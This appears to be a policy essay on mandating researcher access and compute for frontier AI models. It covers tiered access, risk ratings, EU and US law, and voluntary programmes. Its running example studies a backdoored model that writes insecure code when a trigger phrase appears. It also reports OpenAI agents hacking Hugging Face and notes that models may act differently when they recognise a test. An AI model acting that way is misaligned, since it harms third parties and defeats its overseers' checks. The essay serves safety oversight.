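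Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a "research API" for outside researchers. It would offer fixed versions of models that stay available after newer ones come out, as well as fine-tuning, control over sampling, and the scores behind each choice of token. Researchers would also get more information about how the developer trained the model, and access to "model families", which are sets of models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning. The researcher in the example needs something like a model family for the comparison in her last test.

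The research API leaves out access to model internals, which Bucknall and Trager considered too sensitive to grant while the methods that would use it were still immature. That was reasonable in 2023, when their interviewees thought interpretability techniques didn't yet work well on the largest models. It looks less reasonable now, because Charnock and colleagues cite later experiments on open models in which white-box methods found behaviours that prompting had missed.

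Bucknall and Trager would give sensitive information about a model only to the most trusted researchers, who would have to keep it confidential. They accept that this could limit what those researchers publish. A mandate would have to specify which details a developer may keep confidential. Otherwise, the researchers who know most about a model might have the least freedom to report their findings.

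### How much machine time a study takes

It is hard to find published figures for how much compute each kind of study needs. Bucknall and Trager quote a PhD student who found that API charges add up when an experiment needs enough samples for statistical significance, but they give no amounts. Solaiman and colleagues' hardware estimates for Llama 3.1 405B allow some rough calculations.

Behavioural testing takes fairly little compute. A compressed copy of the model fits on eight H100 chips, so a full day of prompting uses 192 accelerator-hours. Interpretability may not need much more. Recording activations for a week on twelve chips, at the model's original precision, uses about 2,000 hours. Computing gradients takes more memory, and a researcher who often revises what she is looking for will need more time. Being able to run her own code and get results quickly may matter more to her than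 the number of chips.

Full fine-tuning costs more, about 17,700 hours for the example's eighteen runs.

Some researchers need to train small models from scratch, for instance to find out whether a hidden behaviour depends on when the model first sees the trigger. Upadhyay and colleagues allow 7,400 hours for a model of eight billion parameters, which is probably optimistic. At that rate, a study that trained three versions three times each would need 66,600 hours, nearly four times as much as the whole fine-tuning experiment. A much smaller model might be enough and would need far less compute.

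That last kind of study uses the most compute and needs no access to closed models. Interpretability research on a frontier model needs only modest compute but very sensitive access. A single set of tiers, each bringing both deeper access and more compute hours, would therefore suit neither group, and would push people to apply for permissions they don't need in order to get the hours.

### Which kinds of access are riskiest

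The best available guide to the risks is a matrix that Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026 for RUSI, a British defence think tank. With support from Google, they consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier developers, and rated how much each of eight kinds of access contributes to threats such as model theft, tampering and accidental leaks. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and the ratings are based partly on threats that nobody has yet seen in practice.

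Hurel and colleagues consider write access to a model's internals the riskiest kind. They rate it as high-risk for tampering, bypassing safeguards, repurposing the model for harm, and access that lasts after it should have ended. They rate read access to the internals as high-risk for theft and accidental exposure. Sending prompts and seeing evaluation data have the lowest overall risk in their ratings, though prompting is still high-risk for finding ways around safeguards, which evaluators are often trying to do.

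They count fine-tuning as a form of write access, so it falls into their riskiest group. Charnock and colleagues put it in AL2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a researcher who fine-tunes a separate copy that only she can use doesn't change the model that customers get. The high rating for tampering makes most sense for someone who can alter the model in service. The researcher could still make her copy dangerous, so the developer has to control it.

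Hurel and colleagues warn that access to a developer's infrastructure, meaning things like server architecture and network details, is the hardest kind to detect and revoke. But a researcher who submits a job and waits for the results needs time on the cluster but not control over it.

The names of the levels can cause confusion because they mean different things in different proposals. Hurel and colleagues borrow the labels AL1 to AL3, but their AL2 includes some activations and their AL3 includes the weights. Charnock and colleagues list activations only at AL3 and don't list a copy of the weights at any level. A law that gave researchers "AL2 access" would have to define the term.

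### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below pairs model permissions with compute time. It is an illustration that nobody has proposed. The hour limits are guesses based on the estimates above, for H100 chips and a model about the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Tier | Permitted operations | Information | Machine time and duration | Who could qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Query | Automated prompts to fixed versions of released models | Exact version, system prompt, topics of safety training | Up to 500 accelerator-hours over 6 months | Anyone with a confirmed identity and a short research plan |
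| 2. Fine-tune | Tier 1 plus fine-tuning separate copies on any data, log-probabilities, filters on or off, model families | Tier 1 plus fine-tuning methods and descriptions of internal tests | Up to 25,000 hours over 12 months | Teams with a reviewed proposal and basic security |
| 3. Inspect | Tier 2 plus activations, gradients and the researcher's own code, all on the developer's machines | Tier 2 plus training-data details and full internal test reports | Up to 50,000 hours over 18 months | Named individuals who pass vetting |
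| 4. Work inside | Most of what a staff researcher can do, including with unreleased models | Internal documents and conversations with staff | A guaranteed share of the internal research queue for 1 to 2 years | A few people in residence |

Researchers who want to train small models from scratch would apply for a separate compute-only grant of up to 75,000 hours. They wouldn't need the vetting required for access to a closed model, and they could use the hours on anyone's chips.

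Tier 1 deliberately gives less access than AL1. Evaluators at AL1 may use models with reduced safeguards, which would be reckless to offer to everyone with a research plan. In this schedule, researchers can't turn the filters off until Tier 2.

### The fine-tuning experiment under the schedule

The researcher starts in Tier 1, where she runs her several thousand coding prompts on a fixed version of the model. She finds more flaws when the phrase appears. The count may be too low, since the filters are still on, but it gives reviewers some evidence that her suspicion is worth pursuing.

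In Tier 2 she repeats the baseline with the filters off and does her eighteen runs, which use about 17,700 of her 25,000 hours. She rewords the trigger and tests each altered copy again. Then she tries to bring the behaviour back by fine-tuning on a few examples of insecure code. She needs what Charnock and colleagues call unfiltered fine-tuning for this, because a commercial service might well reject her training data as harmful. She also fine-tunes a similar model that never had the behaviour on the same examples, and compares how quickly the two learn it.

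The deadline would cause trouble for the researcher if she had only the evaluators' minimum of twenty business days, or about 28 calendar days. Eighteen one-day runs on the same set of chips would take 18 of those days, leaving ten for everything else. With a year, she would have time for a failed run and a second idea.

The check on internal activity is the only part she can't do in Tier 2, because she doesn't have permission to see activations. She has to apply for Tier 3 to do it. She already has enough compute, since half a day on twelve chips for the original model and each of the eighteen copies comes to about 2,700 chip-hours, and she has 7,300 left.

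Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher can train a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in a model's activations, without seeing the activations themselves. She could write the probe and have the developer run it and return only the score. One of their interviewees thought some interpretability work could be done this way, but another was doubtful because the results would still reveal a lot about the model's design. For a single well-defined check, this seems worth trying before anyone goes through full vetting. It would work badly for a researcher who doesn't yet know what pattern she is looking for.

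### Working inside the company

The deepest tier adapts Ryan Greenblatt's idea of "pseudo-employees". They might have a company laptop, a building pass, and access to the internal chat and the best internal models. A rough precedent is banking, where some regulators work full-time in a bank's main office. An embedded auditor would have similar access, but a pseudo-employee in this schedule would choose her own research questions.

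The researcher in the example would mainly gain context. She could ask somebody at lunch whether the company had ever trained the model against the behaviour. She could also study a model before its release, while her findings might still lead to changes.

If outsiders could make up at most 5% of a workforce of 5,000, there would be 250 places, and auditors would want many of them. Most people could probably hold a place at only one company at a time. The confidentiality agreement would need a clear limit. For example, the company could have 30 days to remove security details from a paper but no right to block its conclusions. No contract could fix the problem that researchers find it harder to publish an embarrassing finding about people they have worked beside for a year.

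Pseudo-employees would be the only outsiders in the schedule who could use unreleased models as tools for other work. The essay *Model access for third-parties* ranks closing the gap in model access among the top priorities for outside safety groups over the next six to twelve months, mainly because outsiders could then direct billions of dollars' worth of AI labour at making the future go well. A few pseudo-employees at each company would direct far less. To work at that scale, outside groups would need a separate entitlement to heavy use of the newest models, which none of the four tiers provides.

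### Who decides who gets in

Bucknall and Trager would reserve sensitive access for people who are trusted enough and whose projects are relevant enough. Both tests are hard to apply. A university post is an easy sign of trustworthiness, but requiring one would exclude capable independent researchers and admit some careless professors. Requiring a record of safety research would favour people who have already had access. Reviewers could also misjudge relevance, for example by mistaking a researcher's attempt to revive a hidden behaviour for an attack because they didn't know its purpose.

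Vetting should therefore get stricter with each tier. For Tier 1, identity checks and a promise not to misuse the model may be enough. For Tier 3, it would be reasonable to check an applicant's employer, funding and security arrangements, and to give access to the applicant alone, not the whole department. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening staff and ending access automatically after the agreed period. The EU's Digital Services Act has a comparable category of vetted researcher.

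Developers know the most about their models and what could go wrong, but they also have the clearest reason to turn away a critic. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers' existing programmes could favour research that suited the developers. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board, independent of the developer's own research, that would weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each project. Such a board could still be part of the company, and its members might worry about the company's reputation.

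A regulator could enforce its decisions and would have no product to protect. But it might lack the expertise to judge interpretability proposals, and officials could favour researchers whose conclusions they expected to like. An independent panel seems the best of the three for choosing projects, provided the law requires developers to accept its choices. Bucknall and Trager warn that such a joint body must avoid breaking competition law or strengthening the leading companies' hold on the field. If developers funded the panel directly, they could threaten to withdraw the money.

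The panel could judge the applicant and the proposal, the developer could object on a short list of grounds, such as a specific security risk, and the regulator could settle disputes. This division would make it harder for a developer to reject someone with a vague reference to safety.

Conflicts of interest would be common, because the field is small and many of its experts have worked for a developer, taken its money or hope to be hired by one. Requiring panel members to declare their interests and step aside from cases that involve a recent employer or funder would be more workable than excluding everyone with a conflict, which would leave a panel that knew very little. Applicants need similar checks, especially if they also work with a rival developer. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

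Appeals have to be quick, because a researcher who wins after nine months may find that the developer has retired the model she wanted to study. The panel could set a deadline of a few weeks and require the developer to keep that model version available in the meantime. Developers should be able to appeal as well. Because a leak can't be undone, it would make sense to withhold access to the deeper tiers until the panel decides the appeal.

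### When too many people qualify

Suppose a developer has to set aside a million accelerator-hours a year for Tier 2, enough for 40 full allocations. If 120 teams have sound proposals, someone has to turn most of them away or give everyone less. Cutting each allocation to a third would leave each team about 8,300 hours, and the researcher in the example could do only eight of her eighteen runs. She would probably have to drop the controls or the repeats that make the result believable.

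Peer review is the obvious way to choose among proposals. Reviewers can spot a study whose design can't answer its research question, or a request for far more compute than the work needs. They are less likely to agree on how to rank good proposals of similar quality. They may also prefer familiar methods, which is a drawback when the purpose is to find problems that developers' own staff have overlooked.

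A queue is simpler than having reviewers choose, and it avoids favouritism. But it gives an advantage to teams with enough staff to apply on the first day, and an urgent study of a new model might wait behind many routine ones. A lottery avoids both reviewers' tastes and the rush to apply, though an excellent proposal could still lose the draw.

A mixture of review and lottery would probably work best. Reviewers would reject weak applications and grant compute hours to the few that were clearly important or urgent, and a lottery would distribute the remaining hours among the rest. The reviewers could reserve a share for teams that want to repeat an earlier study, since replications rarely win when applications are judged on novelty. Teams that weren't using their hours would have to give them back.

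In the deeper tiers, staff may be scarcer than chips. Charnock and colleagues expect expanded access to strain developers' staff, who have to set up safeguards and answer questions, and they suggest appointing a dedicated liaison. One liaison might handle dozens of Tier 2 projects that run on a standard service, but a Tier 3 project with its own code would take much more of an engineer's time. A law that guaranteed only accelerator-hours could leave researchers without the technical help they need to use them.

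## What must developers already provide under laws and pending bills?

The European Union comes closest to giving outside researchers what the four-tier schedule would. Developers that sign its voluntary Code of Practice commit to letting some outside evaluators use their models for free and to giving evaluators a compute budget for certain tests.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who gets access | Compute for outsiders | Who can enforce it |
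|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, evaluations before release | Voluntary, in effect | Outside evaluators whom the developer picks | "Adequate" budgets, no number | The EU's AI Office, through the AI Act |
| EU Code, monitoring after release | Voluntary, in effect | Outside evaluators, possibly including academics | No stated budget | The EU's AI Office, through the AI Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Law | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Not mentioned | The Commission |
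| FRONTIER Act | Pending federal bill | Auditors and licensed verifiers | None | Federal and participating state attorneys general |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | State laws | No known access for researchers | None known | No known role for researchers |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | State laws | Nobody, since they deal with auditors' status | None known | No access duty to enforce |
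| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal and external auditors | None reported | Nobody |

### What signing the EU Code means

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which means large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The people who drafted the safety chapter of the Act's Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

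The Act describes the duties in general terms. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns them into detailed measures. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, checks whether companies comply with the Act. A company that signs the Code commits to carrying out its measures and can cite them as evidence of compliance, though not conclusive proof.

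CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the access terms. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025, and could therefore argue that it meets its legal duties without giving evaluators everything the Code describes.

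### Evaluations before release

Signatories to the Code of Practice must fully assess a model's systemic risks before putting it on the EU market. Under Appendix 3.5, independent outside evaluators take part in the assessment alongside the company's staff and should get the same kinds of resources.

Appendix 3.4 lists those resources. Model access can include activations, gradients, raw output scores, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, each "as appropriate". Evaluators should also get relevant training data, the system prompt and earlier test results. They should have enough time, and under the Code at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. Engineers should help them fix software bugs, or refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is.

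Evaluators should also have "adequate compute budgets", including enough for long, simultaneous and repeated runs. No other measure in the table is known to commit developers to giving outsiders compute, and even access levels AL1 to AL3 do not include it.

But "adequate" is vague. An evaluator who wanted the 17,700 accelerator-hours that the hidden-behaviour experiment needs could point out that the Code lists fine-tuning among the ways to bring out everything a model can do. The company could reply that two or three runs would be enough. No independent panel would settle the dispute, so in practice the company would decide.

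The AI Office could find out about it later. For each model, a signatory must send the office a report that describes the access and resources outside evaluators received. The signatory can instead arrange for the evaluators to send this description themselves. An evaluator who had a week and too few chips could then report that.

A company may skip outside evaluation of a new model that is at least about as safe as one it can treat as a safe reference. Roughly, the new model must not create a materially different danger, score meaningfully higher on relevant benchmarks, or have any other known difference that would increase the risk. A small, cheap model could qualify, but a new flagship rarely would.

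The company may also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early and couldn't appoint anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a reasonable search. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception makes sense while good evaluators are scarce, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that hardly anyone would accept.

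The people who benefit from these appendices are closer to auditors than to researchers. They need expertise in the relevant risk, good information security and a willingness to keep commercial secrets. The company appoints them to help with an assessment it already has to do. Every assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. A test for hidden security flaws might fit under cyberattacks or loss of control, but the company would have to agree that it was worth doing.

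### Free access after release

The Code of Practice's terms for monitoring a model after release are closer to real research access. Under Measure 3.5, a signatory gives "an adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' written reasoning where available. The exemption for models that are similarly safe or safer applies here too.

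The company chooses how to provide access. It can use an API, let evaluators work on its premises, supply hardware or publish the weights. It must also publish its criteria for judging applications, though it can be stricter with applications for the version with fewer safeguards.

It is unclear whether a university researcher counts as an evaluator. The Code's examples of monitoring include supporting scientific study by academics and independent researchers, which suggests that a university researcher could reasonably apply. But companies only have to take those examples into account, and they write the selection criteria themselves.

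The protections for evaluators are better than the selection process. A company may not train its models on their tests without permission. It also may not take legal or technical action against them for testing a model or publishing what they find, provided they meet five conditions:

- They don't deliberately disrupt the service without permission.
- They don't deliberately misuse confidential user data, and they delete any that they come across.
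- They don't deliberately use their access for anything that seriously endangers the public.
- They don't use their findings to threaten the company or anyone else.
- They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure can't let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks), except in unusual cases such as a finding that would itself increase the risk. This is close to what the researcher in the example needs, because she would know before she started that the company couldn't simply suppress her paper. The rule would do less for somebody who depends on being invited back. A company annoyed by a paper could reject its author's next application and give some other reason, and retaliation would be hard to prove.

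With this access she could run her baseline on a version with few or no safeguards, reword the trigger phrase and test again, all without paying for tokens. She couldn't go further, because Measure 3.5 doesn't list fine-tuning or activations, and the compute budgets in Appendix 3.4 are for the teams that carry out the full risk assessment. The company could choose whether to give her access through the API or on one of its own machines. She would also have no right to see a model that the company used only internally.

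If the company rejected a researcher, the Code would give her no appeal. She could write to the AI Office, which might ask whether two or three evaluators are an adequate number for a model with hundreds of millions of users. The office could press the company to admit more people, but she might not be one of them.

### The Commission's power to look for itself

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission itself evaluate a model when the information a company has supplied isn't enough to judge whether the company is complying, or when the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to do the work, and it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

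This power also covers companies that never signed the Code. The Commission has been able to enforce requests for access to models since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. It isn't clear whether the Commission has enforced any yet.

Article 92 serves the regulator, although the experts could well be academics who want to study the same models for their own research. The Commission would set the question and decide when the work was finished. The article leaves the details, including how the Commission selects experts, to implementing rules. Those rules could matter a lot to researchers, for example by letting experts publish their methods or requiring them to keep everything secret.

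The article doesn't mention computing time. "Other technical means" might cover running a job on the developer's cluster, and an evaluation that needed fine-tuning would be a good test of whether it does. A developer might argue that access to a model doesn't include thousands of hours on its chips.

### What the FRONTIER Act would give auditors

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed American bill on access. It would cover developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Any later fine-tuning by the developer would count towards the total.

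The duties increase with the size of the company. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Every covered developer would have to publish a report on each new model, but only the two larger groups would have to give outsiders access.

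A large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor would get access to the records, staff and systems she reasonably needed. But the developer could require her to work on its premises and restrict what she copied or wrote down.

A very large developer would also have to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, whereas the verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months and also examine models used only internally.

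The verifier would have stronger rights than the auditor. It could request unredacted material, and the developer could impose only reasonable security and confidentiality rules, narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. If the developer materially limited the verifier's access, the verifier would have to describe the limit in its report. A research mandate would benefit from copying this rule, because a developer might hesitate to refuse a request if the refusal would be published.

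The researcher in the example could get access only by working for one of these organisations. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract part of an assessment to a group with specialised expertise, and her lab might qualify. The lab would then be bound by the verifier's confidentiality duties and conflict-of-interest rules. It would also have to connect her question to "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model that plants security flaws in widely used software could plausibly do that much damage, but plenty of worthwhile safety research has no link to incidents on that scale.

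Her findings would then go into the verifier's report, which the developer would publish with redactions. Only certain officials could ask for a review of those redactions.

The bill uses compute only to determine which developers it covers. A verifier might argue that access to "systems" includes the right to run experiments on the company's cluster. That argument seems reasonable for a short test, but it would be hard to defend for anything as large as the eighteen fine-tuning runs. The bill also doesn't set a number of hours that a verifier could insist on.

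Under the bill, sharing a model with a third party mainly for evaluation would not count as deploying it. A company could therefore give outside researchers access to an unreleased model without first publishing the report required for a deployment. The company could not cite that requirement as a reason to refuse access, but this clause would not oblige it to grant access.

The other clause might unintentionally shut researchers out. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the suspension would also cover fine-tuned copies unless the order exempted them. Researchers could then lose the use of their own fine-tuned copies just when people most wanted to know what was wrong with the model. The Secretary could avoid this by exempting safety research, since the bill allows orders that apply only to particular uses.

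If a developer refused access to a verifier, the verifier could refer the matter to the US attorney general or to state attorneys general who had opted in. Those attorneys general could go to court for daily fines and an order to comply. An outside researcher would have no comparable role. Like any member of the public, she could confidentially report a critical safety incident, but the official who received it could choose not to review it, while having to review every report from a developer.

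If the bill passed, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. The whole process could take roughly a year and a half, or longer if the licences took time.

### Where the bill stands after the elections

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

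Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's reworked version would expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. She released an outline on November 19, but there is still no bill text. Ted Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat, is drafting his own testing, auditing and disclosure bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Neither description suggests that the bill would give researchers access or compute.

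Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but expects divided government to leave their scope and timing uncertain. This is because Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues' roundup, four short of the 60 votes most bills need there. They will have at least 259 in the House, 31 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto if every member votes.

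### State laws, and what Congress might do to them

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois SB 315 both deal with safety frameworks. Published frameworks show researchers what a company claims to test for, and a researcher may notice something missing, but reading a framework doesn't replace access to the model. Neither law is known to reserve compute for outsiders or to give researchers a right they could enforce in court.

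California's SB 813 and AB 1405 don't require developers to give outsiders access. A later access law could use AB 1405's register of auditors to check an applicant's identity quickly, but registration wouldn't show that the applicant could design a good interpretability study.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the wider package that produced the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. SB 813 would have a better chance of surviving because it is voluntary, as would AB 1405 because it puts its duty on auditors.

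Section 9 would probably also block a state law that gave researchers access. It covers outside evaluation of how a developer handles catastrophic risk, including any requirement to provide a model, its weights or its training data for that purpose. A state could reply that its law was about science rather than auditing. That argument might work for basic research into how models represent language, but it would be much less convincing for a study of whether a model was sabotaging code, which is the kind of research a state would want to support.

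A compute floor, which would require developers to spend part of a cluster on safety research, might fare better under Section 9 because it doesn't fit neatly into transparency, auditing or incident reporting. But a floor is hard to enforce unless companies report what they spend and someone checks the figures, and Section 9 could well prevent a state from requiring either. Josh Becker's planned California bill includes both requirements, so it might lose the provisions needed to enforce it.

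Trahan's November outline would instead make federal law a minimum and let states keep or pass laws that protect people more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state access mandate would then have a good chance of surviving, though developers might still argue that it makes the public less safe by giving more people access to the weights. This change could matter more to researchers than any of the bill's access clauses.

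### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September is the weakest of these measures. AP's account mentions auditors but not compute or access for independent researchers. A company that ignored the accord might be embarrassed, but outsiders couldn't force it to comply.

The accord leaves room for later regulation, and under it six leading AI companies have accepted outside assessment in principle. A legislator could cite that against a company that claimed it couldn't safely let any outsiders in. It would be less help in an argument over compute, because an auditor who reads documents and interviews staff needs hardly any.

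## Why compel access when researchers could get compute elsewhere?

None of these laws and bills would give the researcher in the hidden-behaviour example both a closed model and the machine time to experiment on it. That is a reason to pass a new law only if she can't get them some other way. The argument for a mandate has four premises:

1. Some important safety research needs frontier models or a great deal of compute.
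2. Outside researchers can't get enough of either.
3. Outsiders contribute something that a developer's own staff can't.
4. Voluntary programmes, public clusters and donors won't fill the gap.

The premises are fairly strong for access to closed models but much weaker for compute, which a researcher with a moderate grant can often rent.

### Research that needs a frontier model

A lot of safety research doesn't need a closed model. More than half of the academic papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample used open models, and those models have improved since. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a much narrower gap between open and closed models, with some open releases close to the best closed systems on cybersecurity tests. Closed models are still better, though, at the hardest work of exploiting software flaws. A researcher who wants to know how hidden behaviours form, or whether fine-tuning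 can ever remove them, can learn a lot from an open model.

But she can't use it to find out whether one company's closed model has such a behaviour, or how that company trains and monitors its systems. The evaluation group Apollo Research gives the example of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem arose long before the finished version that outsiders usually test, so testing that version couldn't have caught it. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

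Apollo stood to gain from this conclusion, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator at the time of publication. But work on open-weight models could not have shown what was happening inside OpenAI.

The need for compute is easy to exaggerate. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the 17,700 hours in the example would cost about $53,000 if the weights were open. Training nine small models from scratch, the most expensive kind of study in the earlier estimates, would cost about $200,000. A funded laboratory could often pay that, though a student couldn't.

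A safety method that works on a small model may fail in a training run thousands of times larger, and testing it at that scale could take more compute than any outside group can afford. Mandating access to compute makes the most sense for this kind of research, but supporting such research would also cost developers the most.

### Who has the chips and the models

Private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. She argues that the academics who remain rely on corporate partnerships for compute, and that this affects which questions they ask. In 2024, Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure* contrasted Stanford's several hundred H100 chips with the 350,000 that Meta expected to have by the end of that year.

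These figures show how concentrated compute is, but outsiders may still be able to get some. The private owners include cloud companies that rent chips to anyone who pays. If Stanford had 400 H100s, the eighteen fine-tuning runs would take up about a tenth of them for 18 days, which would be feasible, though the researcher's colleagues might object.

Restrictions on models are harder to get around. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos-class models for general use. Three days later, the US Commerce Secretary ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to RUSI, the company cut off all customers to avoid compliance problems. Access to Fable later returned, but a researcher halfway through a study would have lost her model in the meantime.

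A mandate on developers wouldn't have helped her, because the government was the obstacle. A state law would be especially weak, since it couldn't override a federal order. A federal law could at least include an exemption for approved researchers, though a government worried about national security might not want one.

Filters can also keep outsiders from using a model they nominally have access to. Researchers who discussed Nardo's argument online that summer had mixed experiences. One said that cybersecurity filters had become a huge problem for research on controlling AI systems. Another complained that Fable refused anything to do with the early stages of training, even for toy models, but later admitted to having tried only a few prompts before giving up. A third had done plenty of similar work without any trouble. One reply said that Apollo had no version of Fable without its filters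 on AI research, but that METR had publicly stated that OpenAI gave it an unfiltered version of GPT-5.6 Sol to test before release.

These anecdotes come from people who cared enough to comment, so they can't show how often filters stop a study. But they suggest that access depends a lot on the company and on who is asking.

Nardo's estimates suggest that the gap could grow much larger, since the February 2029 figures are one point on a steep curve. For June 2028, she estimates that insiders' models speed up software research 2.8-fold, and she guesses that outsiders would get a twofold speed-up if they were three months behind and 1.5-fold if six months behind. By May 2029, the insiders' figure is 1,700-fold, and the outsiders' figures are 84-fold and ninefold respectively. On these estimates, the insiders' advantage grows in eleven months from less than double to between about 20 and 190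 times.

These figures have the same weaknesses as the ones for February 2029. They also depend on the assumptions that superintelligence arrives by May 2029 and that outsiders get exactly the speed-up insiders had three or six months earlier. But if anything like this happened, a panel that took six months to approve an application would recreate much of the gap.

Researchers who study a particular model lose less from a short delay than those who use it as a tool, unless the study was meant to influence the model's release.

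### What outsiders add

A developer's staff know its models better than any outside researcher does, and they can start an experiment without negotiating a contract. It isn't obvious that outsiders would find more problems than staff would with the same compute, and no known study has compared the two groups.

The investigation of the Hugging Face hack is probably the best recent evidence on this question. OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research examine its records. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR at the time, credits METR with revealing the scale of the incident. OpenAI already had the records, and some of its own staff worked on the investigation. The outside researchers mainly added a public account that the company hadn't written.

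Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the assessors had two days on site at first and six in total. There was so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Another month on site would have helped them more than a right to thousands of accelerator-hours.

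Anthropic accepts part of the argument for admitting outsiders. It explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. This gives the public a source other than the company, which is a good reason to admit auditors.

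The case for admitting researchers with their own questions relies more on reasoning than on evidence. A developer has limited staff and many products, and may have no reason to investigate a suspicion that one trigger phrase makes a model write insecure code. An outside researcher can spend a year on it and may be more willing to publish an embarrassing result.

Outside researchers can miss things too. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR story, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). A mandate that gave researchers model weights and chips but no access to employees would waste some of both resources.

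### What developers have given voluntarily

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR has tested models in partnership with developers since 2023, most recently Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR accepts no payment for this work, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens.

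A trusted evaluator can already see models that the public can't, without any law requiring it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies approved which private information METR could publish.

Hatheway writes that organisations without a relationship with a developer often can't get full access to its models and training data. API credits are easier to get, but there is no known total for the credits developers give away, so their share of compute is unknown.

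In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to an internal team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported the following May that the company had never fulfilled the pledge. According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI declined the team's requests for compute, and the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

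The sources were anonymous, and the two executives whom Fortune asked about the decisions didn't respond. But the pledge would have been hard to enforce even with perfect records. A company that promises compute over four years can delay most of it until the last year and still claim to be on schedule. A legal floor would need a quarterly or annual minimum to prevent this.

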